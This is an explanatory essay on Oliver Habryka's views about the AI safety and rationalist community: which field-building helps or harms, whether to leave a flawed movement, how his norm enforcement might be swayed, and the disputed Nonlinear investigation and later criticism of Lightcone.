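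By March 2026, Habryka had come to judge parts of the ecosystem separately. In the comments under Bergal's defence of field-building, he wrote that some of it was predictably very good and some predictably very bad. When another commenter asked how to tell them apart, Habryka answered that the bad kind largely moves people into places where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or to gain power themselves. The good kind, he said, puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on and to be accurate about it.

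He called this the best short test he had, but warned that it left a lot out. He was willing to register predictions about each class, but expected to be wrong about many individual people and organisations.

The test partly answers the problem with averages, because it gives a donor a way to choose what to strengthen. It also relies on something a donor can often observe in advance. Outsiders could not easily have judged Bankman-Fried's character, but they can see that a company selling AI models rewards its staff for better models. By this test, a programme that places safety researchers at such a company looks bad even if they all mean well. Someone who thinks safety staff make these companies much more careful will reject the test, and Habryka did not list results from past programmes that would settle the disagreement.

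### Compared with what?

Habryka returned to the question of quitting in a spring 2026 essay, *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*. He wrote that he sometimes considers it, which baffles his friends, who can't believe that a world without LessWrong, effective altruism and AI safety would be better. He thinks they imagine that nothing would replace the movement. He expects that a "confusing patchwork of metaphorical city-states" would, made up of many small efforts that achieve little but don't all fail together, and that offer less to anyone looking for something to take over.

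This changes what the second premise means, because a movement can be much better than nothing and still be net-negative if it replaced something better. Habryka's example was the field's view of how hard alignment is, which he thinks follows the incentives of the leading AI companies because so many safety researchers work there. He suggested that it might have been better if several existing fields had each thought about AI in their own way, with worse methods but more independence. He drew a limited rule from this: anyone who gathers power for a good cause should have a plan for protecting it from corruption and enemies, beyond trusting the members to stay good.

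One commenter thought the danger was the opposite of what Habryka described, because divided groups are usually easier to capture. The commenter's examples were the Spanish conquerors, who exploited conflicts among the peoples of the Americas, and the Persian kings, who paid Greek cities to fight each other. Habryka replied that AI safety combines the worst of a large organisation and a loose movement. It gathers resources like the former but can't defend them, because it follows a general mood and whoever has the most prestige. He wrote, "I wish we either conquered less, or had more of a plan", and said he would feel better about the movement if it had formal membership and something like courts.

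In his reply, he accepts that more unity could help, and so gives up any general preference for small groups. The objection and the essay are also partly about different quantities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a united movement has a 30 percent chance of capture, and that each of ten separate groups has a 50 percent chance. The average loss is then higher for the separate groups, but if their fates are independent, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand. Separate groups are better if total capture would be catastrophic, and worse if the harm simply grows with the number of groups lost. Their fates may not be independent, however, since ten groups whose members all hope for jobs at the same three companies could easily all be captured.

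LessWrong has no formal membership, and Habryka said he would be surprised if, in ten years, its culture still roughly matched what he wanted. He could hardly think of an online community that had stayed true to its founders' intentions. A commenter suggested Wikipedia as an example. Others replied that it had become politically slanted, though some of them still thought it did the world a lot of good. If they are right, a community can drift from its founders' intentions without becoming net-negative, so Habryka's fear of co-option also depends on the claim that the new direction would be harmful.

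Many readers took the essay as a general warning against gathering power. The next day Habryka published a companion piece, *Let goodness conquer all that it can defend*, to argue the other side. He objected to treating innocence as the highest moral ideal, since people who avoid every compromise leave the outcome to others. He chose the colonisation of North America as a deliberately hard case. He thought people should have fought its atrocities, but he also thought letting it go ahead was better than abandoning it, because of what the United States later did for democracy. He concluded that things have to look very bad before anyone can confidently say it is right to leave a flawed project and start again.

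The American example is a poor guide for someone in Habryka's position because he knows how American history turned out, but nobody knows how AI safety will. Commenters also pointed out that the people who suffered for the result had no say in whether it was worth it, and that there were many choices between carrying on and stopping altogether. Habryka granted that stopping the first settlers might plausibly have been better.

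The companion piece's practical advice doesn't depend on the history. Habryka thought one of the ecosystem's biggest mistakes was letting OpenAI's board members serve part-time, given how difficult it was to oversee such a company. He recommended defending what one has conquered, by which he meant that the trustees who are supposed to keep Anthropic to its mission should work at it full-time and have the power to act if they see something wrong.

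In the comments, Habryka said that people around him were doing some things that might help humanity through the next century and others that were really bad. He asked whether he should stay and fix the project or leave and build a new one. He didn't say how much harm to tolerate, only that the amount couldn't be zero. He said one sign that it might be time to leave is that efforts to bring the people responsible to justice aren't working.

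## Enforcing norms when one's own judgement may be swayed

Habryka had often tried to hold people to account. In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, he told kave that much of the good he had done might have come from "prosecuting what seems to me like bad behavior". He didn't want to give that up, or to judge people only by what they contributed to LessWrong. Promising young researchers came to him who trusted the people around them too much, and he didn't see how he could ignore them. The work brought approval and sometimes change, but it also wore him down, and at times he felt that he was achieving nothing and alienating people.

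He also feared that he would "get got", meaning that others would recruit him into political battles against people who had done nothing wrong.

### α and β

kave had trouble picturing this, and first guessed that powerful people would press Habryka to sideline some obnoxious critics of the AI labs. Habryka said that this didn't capture what it would feel like from the inside, since he wouldn't be aware of any pressure and would sincerely think that the people concerned were behaving immorally. He worried less about critics of the labs, since he trusted his own view of what was good and bad there. He was more likely to go wrong about organisations he hadn't thought much about, as he had with FTX.

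kave tried again with two imaginary organisations. α is the AI safety group of the moment. It has power and a promising plan, and everyone keeps saying it is good. β is working at cross-purposes with α. It has sometimes criticised particular α projects, but mostly it runs projects of its own that make α's work harder, and it doesn't back off when people complain. Habryka ends up angry at β and tries to direct resources away from it, for instance by discouraging people who ask him whether to work there. He agreed that this was closer to what he feared.

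Nobody in the example has to lie to Habryka. β has only declined to get out of α's way, but because everyone admires α, a conflict between their plans looks like a moral fault in β. The damage is also hard to see, since β would get fewer applicants without learning why. Habryka could check his judgement by asking whether α's projects get in β's way just as much. They probably do, and if he isn't angry at α for it, something other than the behaviour is causing his anger at β.

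Habryka added that he expected to investigate shady behaviour often. If someone accused β of something, he would naturally look into it and pass on any bad news he found.

### Which accusations to pursue, and how hard

kave thought that anyone who acts on other people's accusations had better be careful about which ones. Those who come forward aren't a random sample, and the people with the most to gain from trouble for β may come most often. They could also swamp Habryka with more accusations than he could look into, much as attackers overload a website with requests. kave suggested that he could prevent this by investigating only a random selection. Habryka preferred a threshold of severity: he would go further only if a five-minute summary showed something bad enough to be worth his time.

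A severity threshold saves him time, but it doesn't help him tell which accusations are true. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 accusations are true, and 10 percent of the true ones sound severe enough to pass, against 30 percent of the false ones, because people who make things up can make them as bad as they like. Then 8 true and 6 false accusations pass, and the false share rises from 20 percent to 43 percent. If liars are more cautious than that, the threshold could just as easily lower the false share.

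kave's other suggestion was to be less confident when the evidence might be filtered or misleading, and to act less forcefully. Habryka accepted the part about confidence. He rejected the part about force, because the community has no way of adding up many people's moderate efforts into a real response. Medium-strength actions mostly get ignored, he said, and nothing happens unless one person really pushes.

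kave conceded that the right policy might then be to think it 60 percent likely that an organisation is a bad actor and still push for exile. Whether it is right depends on the stakes. If exiling a bad organisation prevents 10 units of harm and exiling an innocent one does 10, pushing at 60 percent gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. But if partisans have filtered the evidence and the true probability is 45 percent, the same push loses 1. Habryka's policy works only if his confidence is accurate, and he had just explained why it might not be. He could also push hard for an inquiry without pushing hard for a punishment, an option neither of them discussed.

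### Why expected value was not the main worry

kave then described three paths. Habryka could accept that bad information would make his efforts less effective and more erratic, and carry on. He could withdraw, because the expected value was too low or because he wanted above all to avoid the worst outcomes. Or he could look for a way round the problem.

Habryka answered that he would feel quite different if only expected value and variance (how widely results spread around the average) were at stake. He worried more that the pressure would change his wider beliefs about alignment research and the risk of catastrophe, as well as his opinion of β.

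Those beliefs are the inputs to any expected-value calculation. If α's friends convince him that α's plan is humanity's best hope, getting in α's way looks like a grave harm, and the calculation comes out against β however carefully he does it. He can't easily correct for this by estimating his error rate, because he would use the same beliefs to decide which of his past judgements were errors. The mistakes wouldn't cancel out over many cases either, since they would all favour whomever he spent his time with.

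He still didn't think he could stop enforcing norms, because he wanted a community to think in and expected people in it to treat him very badly otherwise. Yet enforcement felt "mindkilly" to him, a LessWrong word for the way political conflict stops people thinking clearly. kave agreed that giving up on norms seemed bad, but wondered whether Habryka could enforce them without that effect and asked for more detail.

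### Judging posts without judging people

Habryka said that much of the rest of the world solves this with "narrower interfaces", meaning that people agree to deal with and judge each other only on certain matters. He could say whether β's posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum made valid arguments and helped with alignment, and stay out of everything else. α's friends would then have little use for him. The idea made him very sad because it would be a major departure from the life he had been living. kave liked it better and pointed out that a thoughtful post is thoughtful regardless of what its author has done elsewhere.

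Habryka objected that the community mostly rewards good work with social capital, meaning reputation and what people will do for someone who has it. Only people in good standing can use it. A dispute about whether someone's research was good therefore turns into a dispute about whether that person should stay in good standing, which depends on everything else they have done. He mentioned a researcher who may have made good contributions but could get almost no benefit from them because of their current reputation.

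kave thought a community that paid people only in its own esteem was in trouble. It could also offer money, housing, introductions to interesting outsiders, or kinds of prestige that the wider world recognises, such as academic publications. Habryka replied that paying people was expensive, that he usually didn't control the money, and that a hierarchy based on merit had real benefits. kave said that he didn't control the social capital either. Prestige doesn't behave much like money, because other people can redistribute or revalue it, and it lasts only as long as they keep renewing it.

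Habryka agreed, but thought this was his difficulty. When someone behaves badly outside LessWrong, their prestige can't adjust until people agree that they did something bad. So people press him for a verdict, and if he refuses to give one, he weakens the community's ability to enforce its norms. Cash is simpler, since whoever paid for a good paper doesn't have to reconsider the payment if its author later does something awful.

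Habryka gave moderating LessWrong as an example. He had been more hesitant to ban people who had done good work elsewhere, which seemed reasonable to him. But when others got angry that he hadn't banned someone, he had to defend the decision with a complicated analysis of everything that person had done. He suggested committing the site to neutrality on some matters, or at least having simple rules for when outside conduct counts. kave still saw a complication, because someone with real achievements elsewhere may be more likely to be right when they complain that the whole site has a blind spot.

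Simple rules would probably handle most moderation, since LessWrong has little to give anyone except a platform. Such rules help less with deciding whom to hire or give a desk, where how people treat each other matters a lot.

### The Nonlinear investigation

Lightcone had just finished Ben Pace's investigation of Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation that helped to start new projects. It started when two of Nonlinear's leaders asked to visit the Lightcone Offices in early 2023 and Pace heard that former Nonlinear employees felt badly treated. He wanted to post a one-paragraph warning on the office chat, but the person who had raised the concern feared reprisals against the employees and asked him not to.

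Two former employees eventually agreed to a public post, provided that its accusations were strong enough that people wouldn't dismiss them and leave the two exposed to retaliation. That supports Habryka's view of medium-strength action. It also shows how much work acting on that view can take, because a paragraph that Pace could have written in minutes turned into about 320 hours of work.

Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023) on 7 September. After interviewing 10 to 15 people, he concluded that the two employees had horrendous experiences and that two of the founders were significantly responsible for those experiences and for the employees' silence afterwards. He warned at the top that much of his information came from a search for negative information, and asked readers to allow for that. Nonlinear disputed the account at length that December in *Nonlinear's Evidence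 Debunking False and Misleading Claims*, objecting that Pace had relied mostly on complaints from 2 of its 21 employees.

A week later, a law student who writes as TracingWoodgrains attacked how Lightcone had conducted its investigation, in *Effective Aspersions* (2023). Only five people had been present for most of the disputed events. Lightcone had spent close to a thousand hours investigating and gave Nonlinear's three founders one three-hour call, with the publication date already set. The founders asked for a week to gather evidence and threatened to sue for libel when Lightcone refused. Two hours before publication, a respected member of the community sent messages that contradicted one claim, but Lightcone published it anyway. Habryka later agreed that the claim was substantially wrong as written. TracingWoodgrains wanted a retraction and an apology, even if Nonlinear had behaved badly,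 because the unfair procedure had ruined the case.

Habryka had challenged TracingWoodgrains to ask experienced reporters whether such standards were realistic, and the two wrote a hypothetical case together. Of the three journalists who answered, Katie Herzog would have delayed publication and Helen Lewis would have been very wary of promising her sources a date. Jesse Singal said the decision depended on how well the group could back up its objections, which he thought it should be able to do fairly quickly. Herzog and Singal employed TracingWoodgrains, though neither knew what the question was about.

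Habryka had already defended the refusal to wait when Pace's post came out. He thought the sources faced a serious threat of retaliation, and that a week's delay would use up about 40 hours of productive time. He argued that requests to check one more thing, though each sounds reasonable, together stop most people from publishing anything. Intimidation had kept him from sharing his concerns about FTX more widely, and he counted this among the worst mistakes of his career.

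He also argued that investigators shouldn't promise to run everything by the accused, because some people are very good at talking critics out of their concerns. He expressed the same fear in the dialogue, but here it leads him to limit contact with one side. That helps protect investigators from manipulation by the accused, but it makes them easier for the accusers to manipulate. In kave's example, an investigator would hear about β mainly from α's friends.

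When *Effective Aspersions* appeared, Habryka called it premature. He thought most of the supposed falsehoods it listed were true, and asked people to wait a week or two for Pace's reply. Readers pointed out that he had refused Nonlinear almost the same request, and he admitted that this seemed at least somewhat contradictory. Pace had said he would acknowledge any factual errors, and he was looking closely at the two or three claims in Nonlinear's response that most contradicted his post. Almost a year and a half later, TracingWoodgrains wrote that no reply had come. The missing reply doesn't make the accusations false, but publishing first and correcting later is defensible only if the corrections are published, and the main one wasn't.

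In the comments under *Effective Aspersions*, Jeff Kaufman suggested a compromise that would have met much of Habryka's objection to endless checking. The investigator asks the accused for evidence on the few points where the accused thinks the draft is most clearly wrong, and both sides agree on a deadline. If nothing convincing arrives within a few days, the investigator can reasonably publish. Kaufman concluded that Pace should have waited, because Pace was still learning of false claims in his draft up to the last moment.

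Others argued about whether Lightcone should have been doing this at all. Holly Elmore asked who had appointed it the community's police. A commenter named Jason thought every community needs some way to enforce its norms, and compared Pace to a citizen of classical Athens, where anyone could bring a prosecution and a large jury of citizens decided. Elmore replied that Lightcone was not an ordinary citizen, because it controlled money and influence, and many people who lived on grants would feel they couldn't risk opposing it. This put Lightcone in α's position relative to those people.

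No other body was doing the job. In his closing notes, Pace complained that people wrongly expected justice from the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Chana, a manager on that team, answered that it helps with many problems between people but doesn't see pursuing justice as its mission. Pace didn't want to keep investigating either, and guessed that Lightcone would need about $800,000 a year for it to be worth having someone do such work full-time.

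### Lightcone as the accused

In 2025 a critic named Mikhail wrote *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, which put Lightcone under the same kind of scrutiny. He had told Habryka about another organisation's plans, hoping the two would cooperate, and then asked him to use the information only for that. Habryka refused. Mikhail also objected that Lightcone was willing to rent Lighthaven to AI companies for recruiting. Habryka replied that many of the post's claims were false. He said Mikhail had asked for much more than secrecy, since Habryka would have had to keep the information out of any plan that might hurt the other organisation. He also said he had treated the information as sensitive and would charge AI companies perhaps three or four times the usual cost.

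Habryka is right that such a promise would be very hard to keep. But in the comments under the post, Mikhail quoted a made-up scenario that Habryka had sent him. In it, Habryka tells a colleague that the organisation might move into a new area, and suggests that they perhaps get going on a critical post about its leader's integrity. The criticism might be entirely fair, but they would be hurrying because a rival may be gaining ground, which is close to what happens to β.

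### The dialogue's tentative answer

Near the end of the dialogue, Habryka returned to the idea of giving his overall opinion on many of LessWrong's most popular posts. He hoped that if he kept doing this, people might stop downvoting him whenever he disagreed with the community's usual authorities. kave thought it was worth trying, since even an unpopular comment can have influence, but also expected that success might bring resources and then people who wanted to exploit those resources.

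The plan would make it easier for others to notice if Habryka's judgement was drifting, because they could read his reasons and argue with them. They can't do that with advice he gives a job applicant in private. The plan wouldn't address misconduct away from the site, and if his judgement did drift, he would mislead more readers. He ended by listing things he didn't know how to do, including evaluating most of this material and writing top-level posts, though he thought he could maybe learn.

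Max H, a reader, supported the plan. He thought many popular ideas on LessWrong were confused or wrong, mostly because the subjects are hard and not because anyone was cynical. He wrote that building infrastructure and enforcing norms was one remedy, but he also saw some value in stating true things repeatedly, in different ways, until people absorb them. Another reader asked about EigenKarma, a system that gives more weight to votes from people whom others trust. Someone replied that LessWrong's voting already does a rough version of this. Such a system would spread the judging over many people, but it would still favour those the community already trusts.

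One commenter had been confused by something an influential person or group had said, and was relieved to hear Habryka say in person that it made no sense. The commenter wanted more such opinions in public, but warned Habryka against "single-player thinking", in which a person who feels responsible for everything forgets that others could help. The commenter suggested a formal or informal squad of critical readers. This would reduce Habryka's workload, but it would protect his judgement only if some of the members had different social circles from his.
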